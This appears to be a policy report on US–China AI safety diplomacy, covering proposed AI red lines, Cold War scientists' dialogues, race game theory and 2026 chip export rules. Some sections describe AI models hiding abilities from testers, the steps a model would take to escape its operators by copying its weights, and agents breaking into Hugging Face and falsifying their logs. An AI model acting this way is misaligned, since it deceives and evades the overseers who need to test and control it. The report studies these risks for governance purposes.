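| Help with weapons | A substantial increase in anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or a breach of the biological or chemical weapons conventions | In a controlled trial, people with the model do much better at weapons-related tasks than people with only the internet | "Substantially" |
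| Cyberattacks | A system able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | An agent breaks into a realistic copy of a bank's or hospital's network without a person directing it | "Serious" and "autonomously" |
| Deception | A system able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines | A model repeatedly hides an ability in tests that it shows elsewhere | "Consistently" |

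A laboratory could detect a prohibited ability before anyone was hurt. Power seeking is harder to test because it is an action, so someone has to catch the system doing it and show that the task didn't call for it. For example, an agent that rents an extra server to finish a job faster gains computing power, but few people would consider that a threat.

Tests of whether AI can help people make weapons use harmless substitutes for the dangerous steps, because having volunteers make a pathogen would be irresponsible. The London signatories cite controlled studies in which AI gave substantial help with writing virology protocols, and others in which it helped non-experts with some laboratory steps. Whether these results amount to a substantial increase in the ability to design a weapon is a matter of judgment.

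Deception is the most troublesome red line because it makes tests for the others less reliable. A model that successfully hides an ability gets the same test result as one that lacks it. Researchers can compare the model's behavior in tests and in ordinary use, or study its internal workings, but finding no sign of deception does not prove that there is none.

Whether the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 crossed a red line depends largely on the undefined words. It looks like an autonomous cyberattack by OpenAI's agents, but nobody has defined how much damage counts as serious. One could also argue that agents capable of this attack could have done serious damage elsewhere, so OpenAI had crossed the line before the attack began. The agents' falsified logs were certainly deceptive, but the deception entry covers only misleading people about the other red lines, and one incident doesn't show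 that the agents could do it consistently.

### The hard case: replication

To escape its operators by copying itself, a model would have to obtain its weights, the large files of numbers that make up the model, and find computing power elsewhere, either by paying for it or by breaking into other computers. Then it would have to install the weights, start the copy, and keep it running while people tried to shut it down.

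Tests usually measure these steps separately, as the UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench did in April 2025. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model then available could complete more than half the tasks in 15 of 20 groups. Models could rent servers and copy weights from lightly protected machines, but struggled to pass identity checks and keep a copy running. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat. Models have improved a great deal since, so those failures no longer offer much reassurance.

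Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University had made a much stronger claim in December 2024 in a paper titled *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They gave an open-weight model from Meta and another from Alibaba tools for running commands on a computer, and told each to replicate itself. Meta's model produced a separate, working copy in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. Pan signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai in July 2025.

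That same month, Shanghai AI Lab published a risk framework with its own red lines, including one for self-replication, and a report that tested 18 models against it, according to Concordia AI, which co-wrote the framework. The report found that no model had crossed the red line, although some had passed the lower warning level. Two research groups in the same city had reached opposite conclusions about self-replication within eight months, using different tests and drawing the line in different places.

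Pan's experiment shows that a model can do the technical work of starting a copy of itself. It is less clear whether the models crossed the Beijing line, which rules out copying without human approval and assistance. The researchers gave approval by telling the models to copy themselves. They also supplied the tools and a computer that already held the weights, which looks a lot like assistance.

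The experiment also left out the hardest steps of an escape. Nobody was guarding the weights, the models did not have to pay for another computer, and no one tried to stop the copies. A closed model's weights sit on its developer's protected servers, so whether it could cross the red line depends on the company's security as well as the model's ability.

A model that fails to show a dangerous ability in a laboratory test may still have it. Another team might give the model better tools or more attempts, and the model might behave differently if it recognises a test. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, notes that companies often test for dangerous abilities they hope not to find, which is different from verifying that a system is safe. The Beijing signatories had asked developers to verify safety. The report adds that Ya-Qin Zhang, a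 co-founder of IDAIS, has called for continued investment in research to define red lines.

A copy of an AI system running beyond its operator's control would be conclusive evidence of a crossing, but the red line is supposed to prevent exactly that. Governments would therefore have to agree in advance on which test result counts as a crossing, such as a complete escape from a closed test network with realistic defences. Some experts would think this too late and others too early, but two laboratories could run the same test and compare results.

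### Liu Chong's alternative

In September 2026 Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, proposed replacing an abstract red line with levels of risk and response that change over time. The institute is a Beijing think tank affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security, so officials may well share some of his thinking, but his proposal is not government policy.

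Applied to replication, such a system might have the following levels. They are an illustration, not Liu's own list.

1. A model can copy itself on a computer that already holds its weights. The developer records this and repeats the test for each new version.
2. It can complete every step of an escape in a closed test with ordinary defences. Outside experts check the result, and the developer improves its security before release.
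3. It tries to copy itself without instructions. The developer stops using it and informs its government.
4. A copy is running outside the operator's control. The governments alert each other and work together to shut it down.

The Fudan result would fall under the first level. Officials could respond to it without deciding whether humanity had crossed a red line, and they could revise the levels as models and defences improved. The approach also fits current Chinese policy. The chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) calls for "tiered and category-based management" of AI risks, and Chinese commentary in October predicted that the next official round of talks would begin with how to grade those risks.

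The main risk is that governments or companies would relax the levels when their own models approached them, though a published red line is harder to abandon quietly. The two countries would also need to agree on the tests behind each level, and technical work can't remove all the politics from that. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua thinks that scientists can work out what evidence to require before a system is deployed, but that where to place a red line remains partly political.

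Graded levels can also include a red line. If developers must stop using a model at the third level, whatever the consequences for them, that level is a red line with warnings before it. The Venice statement proposed a very similar combination in 2024. The US and China would still have to decide who may change the levels and whether any of them requires a developer to stop.

### What governments and companies have adopted

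Neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly adopted the Beijing list. The closest official text is a ministerial statement that the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union, but not China, signed in Seoul in May 2024. It describes help with chemical and biological weapons as a possible severe risk, along with systems that deceive people or replicate without explicit human approval. This is very close to the wording the scientists had used two months earlier, but the ministers did not prohibit anything.

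Companies have mostly chosen thresholds. At the same summit, 16 companies promised to define the levels at which risks from their models would become intolerable. One was Zhipu AI, whose chief executive had signed the Beijing statement. But the scientists borrowed at least as much from the companies on thresholds as the companies did from them. Anthropic and OpenAI had published graded safety policies before the Beijing meeting, and the Venice signatories wrote that their proposal built on such policies.

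In China, 17 companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, and five more had joined by July 2025. A revised version of the commitments added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks, according to Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity news site. Concordia AI found that the revision did not define those risks and that the companies' disclosures were fairly generic. A few days before the revision came out, two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state think tank that leads this work, had signed the Shanghai statement. They could have carried ideas from the statement into the commitments, although the revised commitments contain no red lines.

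Xi's language has moved closer to the scientists' concerns. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, he made his first known reference to loss-of-control risks specific to AI, according to the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. DigiChina is not sure he meant the same thing as AI safety researchers. The day before, an essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal had used a broader idea of human control that included preserving people's judgment and power. Xi's remark is therefore closer to a general principle than to a red line.

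Outside the two governments, the idea of red lines has spread and become less precise. More than 200 public figures backed a *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in 2025. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* describes a proposal for endorsement at global forums by 2026, followed by a binding treaty. Participants at a workshop in Athens discussed seven areas, including children's safety, autonomous weapons and human rights, but The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) notes that they did not fully agree on the specific lines. Adding areas attracts people concerned about different dangers, but it also gives Washington and Beijing more definitions to dispute.

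Of the scientists' requests, the one for incident reporting and contingency plans has come closest to official policy. They made it in Venice two years before Trump and Xi approved an incident channel. But the American UN resolution of March 2024 had already encouraged incident reporting, and the break-ins of 2026 gave both governments a more pressing reason to act.

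## What US–Soviet scientific dialogues achieved, and whether they are a model

Supporters of unofficial AI talks often point to the Cold War, when American and Soviet scientists met for decades while their governments were enemies. They claim those meetings changed policy in both countries. Evangelista (1999) makes the fullest case for this in *Unarmed forces*, using Russian archives and interviews with activists and policymakers.

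Scientists in unofficial talks could influence policy by suggesting something neither government had considered, or by carrying a message that a leader would not believe from an official. They could also show by experiment that a disputed measure was technically possible, and give arguments to people inside a government who already wanted a change.

A resemblance between what scientists proposed and what governments later did is weak evidence that the scientists influenced policy, because both may have responded to the same events. A document showing that an official took up the scientists' idea is much stronger evidence, and such documents exist for a few Cold War cases.

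### Pugwash, Dartmouth and the 1963 test ban

The Pugwash Conferences began in July 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss nuclear weapons. By 1962 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a ban on nuclear tests for four years. They could not agree about underground tests, which are easy to mistake for earthquakes. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, while Soviet leaders thought the inspectors would be spies.

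At a Pugwash conference in London that September, American and Soviet scientists proposed a way around this. Each country would accept sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", which could record tremors without foreign staff. In December Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered President John F. Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year.

The idea had moved from an unofficial meeting into a leader's letter within months, but the treaty of August 1963 did not use it. Washington wanted at least seven inspections, and neither side would give way. Instead, the governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from outside, and left underground tests legal. Britain and the United States had formally proposed a ban of this kind in August 1962, before the London conference. The Cuban missile crisis and public fear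 of radioactive fallout also gave both leaders strong reasons to settle.

The Dartmouth Conferences probably did more for the treaty, though indirectly. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, started them in 1960 for writers, scholars, businesspeople and former officials. A contact he made at the third conference, held in Massachusetts during the missile crisis, led to a trip to Moscow on behalf of the Vatican, where he met Khrushchev. In April 1963 Cousins saw Khrushchev again, carrying a message from Kennedy. Khrushchev complained that the Americans had misled him about how many inspections they would accept. Cousins reported this to Kennedy and urged him to make a fresh approach. On 10 June Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech that announced new test-ban talks in Moscow.

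Much of this story comes from Cousins's own memoir, and Kennedy had other advisers who wanted the same thing. By April Cousins was carrying messages for a president, so he was closer to an envoy than a private participant. The conference had introduced a useful messenger, but its discussions did not produce the treaty.

### The Soviet change of mind on missile defence

The Soviet turn against missile defence is a better example of a new idea changing policy. In the early 1960s Soviet leaders thought defences were obviously good because they protected people. Some American scientists had come to believe that defences could make war more likely. If one country built interceptors, the other would build more missiles to get past them. In a crisis, the country with the defences might also be tempted to strike first, because its interceptors would then face only the few enemy missiles that survived.

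The American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented this argument at a Pugwash conference in India in early 1964. The Soviet participants were sceptical, but the Americans kept raising it for several years, both at Pugwash and in a smaller group led by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty. Soviet leaders took longer to persuade. When President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary made the same case at a summit in New Jersey in June 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin rejected it angrily. A month later Andrei Sakharov, a leading Soviet weapons designer, wrote to the leadership in favour of an agreement. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to two small defence sites.

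Soviet leaders may instead have feared a race they would lose, especially since their own system around Moscow worked poorly. The dates fit this explanation too. On 24 June 1968 the US Senate voted to keep funding an American missile defence system, and three days later the Soviet foreign minister announced that Moscow was ready to discuss limits on missiles and missile defences. In that case the scientists made a smaller contribution, by giving Soviet leaders a respectable reason to stop.

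Abrams (2001), reviewing Evangelista's book in *The End of the Cold War*, says the book carefully compares the scientists' role with such alternatives and makes a strong case for their influence. However, Abrams had helped lead International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, one of the groups whose influence the book examines.

### The National Academy's committee

The US National Academy of Sciences, an independent body that advises the government, set up its Committee on International Security and Arms Control in 1980, and in 1981 the committee began meeting regularly with a group from the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The committee's members included physicists who had worked on weapons and advised presidents, so they knew the subject and could get meetings with officials in Washington.

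The two groups kept meeting after official talks on nuclear arms broke down in late 1983, and those talks did not resume until March 1985. It is hard to identify a government decision that the committee changed, and the committee did not try to produce public agreements. Its record is better evidence that scientists can stay in contact through a diplomatic freeze than that this contact changes policy. In 1988 the committee also began talks with Chinese weapons scientists.

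### The seismic monitoring experiment of 1986

The best-documented case began as a private project. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, suspended Soviet nuclear tests that summer and asked the United States to do the same. President Ronald Reagan refused, citing doubts about verification.

At a workshop in Moscow on 22 May 1986, Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that American and Soviet scientists jointly run seismic stations near each country's main nuclear test site. Yevgeny Velikhov, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, got his government's approval for the basic idea within six days, according to *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran 1987). The NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks, and the team set up its first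 station in Kazakhstan on 9 July. By the end of August it had three, each about 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site.

*The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) published Soviet papers that a Central Committee staff member had kept. They show that the armed forces strongly opposed the monitoring project and that Velikhov pushed hard to persuade both them and Gorbachev. To satisfy the military, he and Cochran agreed to turn the monitors off if the Soviet Union resumed testing.

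The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 26 February 1987. From then on, a military official flew to each station a few days before a test to shut down and seal the instruments. In the first two months the stations were off about half the time. Cochran thought this did little scientific harm, because the project's main purpose was to show that scientists could confirm the absence of secret tests. The shutdowns also gave the NRDC advance notice of Soviet tests, which Moscow had never provided before.

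The stations also helped with a dispute over the size of Soviet tests. A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb, and the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain how seismologists estimated the yield, *q*, from the magnitude of the seismic waves, *M*:

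*M = A + B* log *q* + bias correction

The constants *A* and *B* came mainly from American tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under Kazakhstan weakens them less, so an explosion there looks larger than the same explosion in Nevada. Without a correction, the Nevada formula put an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska at 300 kilotons. For Soviet tests, the US government used a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, so some of them appeared to break the limit.

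The new stations could measure this difference more directly by recording American tests from Kazakhstan. Cochran reported that the first results were consistent with Soviet compliance. Stations inside a country can also record several kinds of seismic wave, which lets analysts combine the yield estimates from each. If one method is accurate to within a factor of two, 95% of its estimates for a 150-kiloton test will fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Combining three independent methods of that accuracy reduces the factor to 1.5.

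The Reagan administration was not persuaded. It limited visiting Soviet seismologists to seven days in the country. It also barred them from the proposed American stations unless they first attended a nuclear test in Nevada and watched a demonstration there of CORRTEX, the administration's preferred method of measuring explosions. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed 12 government-run stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the proposal, while an administration witness told Congress that seismologists had "no hard data" on Soviet explosions.

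Official cooperation came later. In April 1988 an American university consortium and the US Geological Survey started a joint programme with the Soviet Academy, with about 20 stations planned. The same year, each government measured an explosion at the other's test site in the Joint Verification Experiment, which Bucknall and colleagues credit with helping arms control agreements. The Senate approved the 1974 treaty in September 1990. Governments finished a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, but it has never entered into force.

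Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the main obstacle to a full ban was that successive American administrations wanted to continue testing new weapons, and that doubts about verification by seismology gave them a convenient reason. Paine worked for the NRDC and was not neutral, but he cites a former Pentagon official who wrote, after leaving office, that some people in government saw the limits of CORRTEX as virtues because time spent on it would delay a ban.

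The experiment broke a rule of Soviet secrecy almost immediately. In Washington, it gave members of Congress a basis for further action, but it could not persuade a president to want a test ban.

### Velikhov's other experiments

Velikhov later used the same method elsewhere, with mixed results. In February 1987 he proposed inviting Americans to Sary Shagan, a secret site where the Pentagon claimed the Soviet Union had lasers that could attack satellites. The Central Committee refused five days later. According to Hoffman, its staff had warned that the visitors would notice how old the equipment was.

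That September Velikhov did get permission to take members of Congress, scientists and journalists to an unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty. The visitors took more than 1,000 photographs. The next month Gorbachev promised to suspend construction for a year, but the Reagan administration insisted that he dismantle the radar. The Soviet government did not publicly admit the violation until 1989.

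In July 1989 Velikhov finally brought American scientists to Sary Shagan. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, found the laser site "sort of a relic". Three days earlier the group had tested whether radiation detectors could find a nuclear warhead on a Soviet cruiser. The visits corrected an exaggerated American view of Soviet technology, but they came after Gorbachev had decided to slow the arms race.

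### Helping a rival make its weapons safer

Sharing nuclear safety technology is a closer parallel to much of what scientists discuss on AI. In the early 1960s the United States developed permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without a code from setting off a nuclear weapon. It shared basic designs with the Soviet Union, according to Bucknall and colleagues. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the warheads worked.

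Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied such decisions in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) by comparing American cooperation with the Soviet Union (later Russia), with China and with Pakistan. Ding argues that goodwill between governments is not enough when a safety technology is complicated. A simple lock can be described in a speech, but more advanced systems depend on practical knowledge that engineers have to teach each other. They will do this only if they have worked together long enough to trust the other side not to misuse it.

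Unofficial contact can therefore be valuable even if it doesn't change anyone's policy. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws the same lesson from the locks, that experts who know each other now may make cooperation possible later. But RAND also warns that helping China with AI safety could improve Chinese AI in other ways, and thinks it may be safer to discuss risk management and incident reporting. If Washington follows that advice, the experts will have fewer chances to build the relationships Ding describes.

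American and Chinese nuclear scientists have had such a relationship. It began after the political opening of the early 1970s, when the United States led in every part of the field and China was "eager to learn" (Hecker 2026, *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*). The two countries' weapons laboratories stopped working together directly in the late 1990s, amid American accusations that China had stolen warhead designs.

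Some contact continued despite this. Stanford University and Chinese agencies ran technical projects on nuclear risks, including terrorism, from 2014 to 2020, according to *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023). In July 2026, experts from the two countries met at a nuclear security centre outside Beijing that their governments had opened together ten years earlier. NTI (2026), which co-hosted the meeting, reports that official cooperation there had broken down. Much like the National Academy's committee, American and Chinese nuclear experts kept talking when officials did not.

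### How much credit the scientists deserve

People remember the meetings that preceded a treaty and forget the many others. Pugwash has held conferences for almost seventy years, but histories of arms control mention only a few of them. The 1986 project also had failures. In February 1987, Velikhov invited experts from two American weapons laboratories to a workshop on measuring explosions, but they did not attend.

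Accounts of the dialogues' successes tend to come from the participants. Cochran's account is a speech he gave on receiving a prize for the project. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997* (1997), Velikhov claims that he and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior Soviet general, secured the Soviet moratorium on anti-satellite tests in August 1983. He was in a position to know, but he was describing his own success fourteen years later.

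Critics also doubt that Soviet delegates were independent, and the Central Committee's decision on the seismic stations is good evidence for this view. The *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986) approved the project, appointed Velikhov to lead the Soviet side, and ordered the propaganda department to publicise it with a *Pravda* interview and a television report. A leading Soviet scientist told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that the purpose was to convince sceptics that a test ban could be verified. One of the Americans said in the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts* that he strongly suspected Moscow had reasons "other than just scientific", but he still thought the experiment worthwhile.

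However, the resolution is dated 9 July, six weeks after Velikhov signed the agreement and five days after the Americans arrived in Moscow. By then he had already argued with the military for permission, and had done much to bring about the instructions he was following. A delegate with no connection to the leadership would have been freer to speak, but could not have opened a closed region of Kazakhstan.

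A more serious objection is that leaders' choices, rather than the dialogues, explain the outcomes. Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests almost a year before the stations existed. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in *International Security* in 2000 that economic decline forced the Soviet Union to retreat from the Cold War. On this view, Gorbachev listened to reformers because he could no longer afford the old policy. Others see Reagan's military build-up as the main cause. Abrams answers that individuals and international groups were at least partly responsible for Gorbachev's moratorium and his later disarmament proposals, since the Soviet defence and foreign ministries had not come up with them.

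The two explanations can be combined. Economic pressure can explain why Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons, but not why he let a foreign environmental group put instruments near his main test site. The scientists came up with that option, and Velikhov could take it to him. The same evidence had little effect in Washington, where the president did not want a test ban. Unofficial talks seem to have mattered most when a leader already wanted to act but did not know how, or needed an answer to opponents at home.

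Evangelista also argues that a highly centralised state gives outsiders few ways in but can act quickly once they persuade the leader. In the United States more people can get a hearing, but Congress, the Pentagon or the next president can block the resulting policy. If this also holds for China, one scientist with access to Xi could matter more than a large conference.

### Where AI is different

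Nuclear tests shake the ground, so the scientists of 1986 had a signal they could measure without relying on the other country's honesty. Missiles and silos are also visible from space. An AI model, by contrast, is a set of files, and testing its abilities requires the developer's cooperation unless the developer has published it. American and Chinese scientists could still run the same tests on open-weight models and compare results. This would show that two rival laboratories can measure a danger in the same way, but it would not reveal what either country keeps on its private servers.

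Scientists have also lost some of their standing with political leaders. Cold War leaders felt they needed physicists, who had built the bomb. Jerome Wiesner attended a Pugwash conference in Moscow in late 1960 and became Kennedy's science adviser weeks later. Scientists in China may still have similar standing. Xi wrote personally in 2024 to Andrew Yao, a co-founder of the AI scientists' dialogues, though the letter concerned Yao's work in education. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the best-known Western scientists in those dialogues, have no comparable position in the Trump administration.

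Companies now hold much of the expertise in AI. In 1986 the Soviet state owned both the test site and the institutes, so it could carry out a scientist's proposal with one decision in Moscow. An American official who accepts a scientist's proposal on AI still has to get several competing firms to carry it out. But company staff, unlike Cold War physicists, can act on what they learn without waiting for a treaty.

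The ABM Treaty came eight years after the 1964 Pugwash paper. An AI proposal that took that long would concern systems no longer in use. But the delays in the Cold War cases were usually political. Velikhov and Cochran went from a proposal to a working station in less than seven weeks because Gorbachev wanted the result. AI experts would do well to prepare a few practical proposals before leaders ask for them, since the opportunity may be short.

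The United States and the Soviet Union also traded little, so scientific conferences were among the few places where their citizens could meet. Americans and Chinese trade, study and publish together on a huge scale. This gives scientists more contacts, but it also gives technical questions a commercial side, since a method for testing AI models, for example, may also help sell them.

Trade controls got in the way of Cold War science too. In 1979 the American delegation at the test-ban talks proposed putting a US seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk, and the Soviet side accepted a few months later. By then the United States had tightened its technology controls after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and it decided it could not supply the equipment, according to van der Vink and Paine. In 1986, by contrast, the NRDC got its export licence in little more than a week. Governments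 can usually make exceptions for safety projects they want to succeed.

### Tracing influence on Lima and the incident channel

Most of the evidence shows only that unofficial US–China talks could have influenced the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had worked through nuclear scenarios, Kissinger had raised AI risks with Xi, and some participants in unofficial talks reported to officials. None of this shows that a negotiator used anything from these meetings.

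The United States had little need for a new idea, because human control over nuclear use was already its official policy. Unofficial talks are more likely to have mattered in Beijing, which had declined the Seoul text only two months before it accepted the Lima wording. Chinese experts could plausibly have told their ministries that the Americans were sincere, or that the narrower wording would not disadvantage China, but this is a guess.

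In one case, official diplomacy clearly influenced the unofficial talks rather than the reverse, when the Lima agreement helped set the agenda for the Brookings–Tsinghua round in Dubai a year later. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the agreement was "a breaking of the seal", proof that the two governments could do something together on AI, and it apparently had that effect on the unofficial talks as well.

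The scientists did at least propose the incident channel in their Venice statement of September 2024, and RAND recommended the subject in January 2025. But Xi had seemed to favour an emergency line since the Woodside summit, and officials could copy the Cold War hotlines, so they did not need scientists to suggest one.

The officials told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that they had returned to the idea because of alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model. The scientists may still have helped them understand why such a model was dangerous, but having had the idea first is not enough evidence to credit the scientists with the discussions.

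The Soviet papers that reveal Velikhov's arguments with the military date from 1986 and 1987, but Hoffman published them more than twenty years later, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Comparable Chinese papers may also take time to become public, or may never do so. In the meantime, American participants could publish what they proposed to officials, and when, so that others can compare those proposals with what the governments later agreed.

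## What stands in the way of agreement

The AI agreements between the United States and China have mostly required little of either country. Neither has accepted a limit on what its companies may build. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in a report carried by The Straits Times that a treaty setting such limits is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Some obstacles come from the technology, and others come from policies that either government could change.

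### When talks can help and when they cannot

Suppose each government can either hold back, for example by not training models beyond an agreed size, or race ahead. The tables below score each outcome, first for the United States and then for China. The scores are illustrative, and higher is better.

In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if it is sure of the other's.

| | China holds back | China races |
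|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Washington expects Beijing to hold back, it gets 4 by doing the same and only 3 by racing. If it expects Beijing to race, it should race too, because it then gets 2 instead of 0. Let *p* be the probability, in Washington's view, that Beijing will hold back. Restraint then gets Washington 4*p* on average and racing gets it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above two-thirds. Talks can help by raising *p*, even if what each government wants stays the same.

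In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing whatever the other does.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a simple model of the AI race, Washington and Beijing each score 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. Each scores higher by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer 3. Talks alone cannot help, because each government would gain by breaking a promise to hold back and knows that the other would too. An agreement therefore has to change the scores, for example by penalizing cheaters. If a cheater who is caught loses 4 points, and inspectors catch cheaters with probability *d*, a government that cheats while the other holds back scores 5 − 4*d* on average. That is less than 3 only if inspectors catch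 more than half of all cheaters.

Rivals who decide every year whether to keep an agreement can punish cheating the next year. But this threat means little to a government that expects the first winner to stay ahead for good. In July 2026, Trump said of the AI race that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win", according to Asia Times (2026).

In May Trump described something close to a prisoner's dilemma when he told Fox News that it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,' when we are competing", as Geopolitechs quotes him. But he ended the same answer by saying he wanted some guardrails. The two remarks are consistent if the incentives differ between parts of AI policy. Neither government gains much from letting terrorists use its models or letting a machine start a nuclear war, so those subjects are at worst assurance games. A cap on the power of new models looks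 much more like a prisoner's dilemma.

### Which dangers each side believes in

Whether a government sees the situation as a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends partly on how dangerous it thinks a race would be. Suppose both governments believe that a race would cause accidents, and that these would lower each side's payoff by an average of 3 points, no matter whose system fails. Every outcome of the prisoner's dilemma except joint restraint is then worth 3 points less. Racing alone falls from 5 points to 2, which is less than the 3 from joint restraint, so the game becomes an assurance game. But both governments have to believe in the danger, because if only Washington does, Beijing still expects to gain by racing.

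At the Geneva talks, the Americans warned of loss of control, an idea the Chinese officials reportedly found academic. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see "no single race, but multiple races", and care more about using AI throughout their economy than about reaching AGI first. If only American companies are trying to build the most dangerous systems, China can argue that preventing the danger is America's job. Some Americans don't believe China's account of its aims. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment described a suspicion that the focus on applications hides a secret AGI programme "in the mountains somewhere".

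The two governments' views moved closer in 2026, and this obstacle probably shrank more than any other during the year. Xiao notes that the Trump administration issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security in June. In July, Xi devoted one of the four parts of his speech at the World AI Conference to safety. The heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai, two leading Chinese developers, have also begun to discuss AGI and safety testing in public. Speeches don't commit either government to act, and Xiao may read them favorably because he wants the dialogue to succeed. But the break-ins by OpenAI's agents also made loss of control much harder to dismiss as theory.

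### The leader and the follower

Even if both governments wanted a limit, they would disagree about where to set it. Suppose the largest American training runs use 10 units of computing power and the largest Chinese runs use 6. A ceiling of 10 for both countries would stop American runs from growing and let China catch up, while a freeze at each country's current level would keep China behind. China would favour the ceiling and the United States the freeze, and neither could show on technical grounds that its choice was the fair one.

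Bessent said in May that Washington could discuss AI with Beijing because "we are in the lead", and that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The same article casts doubt on the size of that lead, citing Stanford University's AI Index, which found that in March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences. However, users' preferences are a poor measure of dangerous abilities such as hacking, where the gap may be wider.

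The country that is behind also has a reason to wait if it expects to be stronger later. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Paul Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can support long training runs at close to the leaders' performance. If they can, Beijing will be in a better position to bargain. Washington may hope they can't, and wait as well. The American measures of 2026 gave both governments more reason to wait for the outcome.

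### Linkage to export controls

Chinese officials have linked AI safety to export controls since the Geneva talks. Fudan University's article calls chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of both governments' sincerity in their AI dialogue. An official who thinks this way will treat each new American restriction as evidence about America's intentions on safety, which lowers *p* in the assurance game. Linking the two issues can therefore block even an agreement that would benefit both sides.

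Washington has tried to keep chips separate from talks on AI risk, and left them out of its September proposal for an incident channel. Then, just before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the most important US chip restriction of the year. The statement was dated 15 November, and the rule took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met.

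The rule deals with rented computing power. BIS had previously advised that renting it out was not an export, because no goods, software or technology reach the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary. The new rule has three main parts, which another law firm describes in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026):

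- **Rented computing power.** A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or certain other countries. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count as one.
- **Five more countries.** Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, with an exception for some American-owned customers.
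- **Existing services.** Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. BIS has since given the deadline as 17 February 2027 and promised to decide case by case, according to VOA.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). The rule's effect will depend on how strictly BIS enforces it.

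The timing may have been deliberate. Trump often threatens or imposes technology restrictions before such meetings, as The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* notes. But the Commerce Department was also under pressure over reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. Whatever the reason, this was what Xiao had warned against in September, when she asked both governments not to impose new restrictions immediately before a dialogue.

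BIS (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule restricting chips and directed its release. Bessent heads the Treasury and also leads the American side of the safety talks, which makes it even harder for him to present chips and safety as separate subjects.

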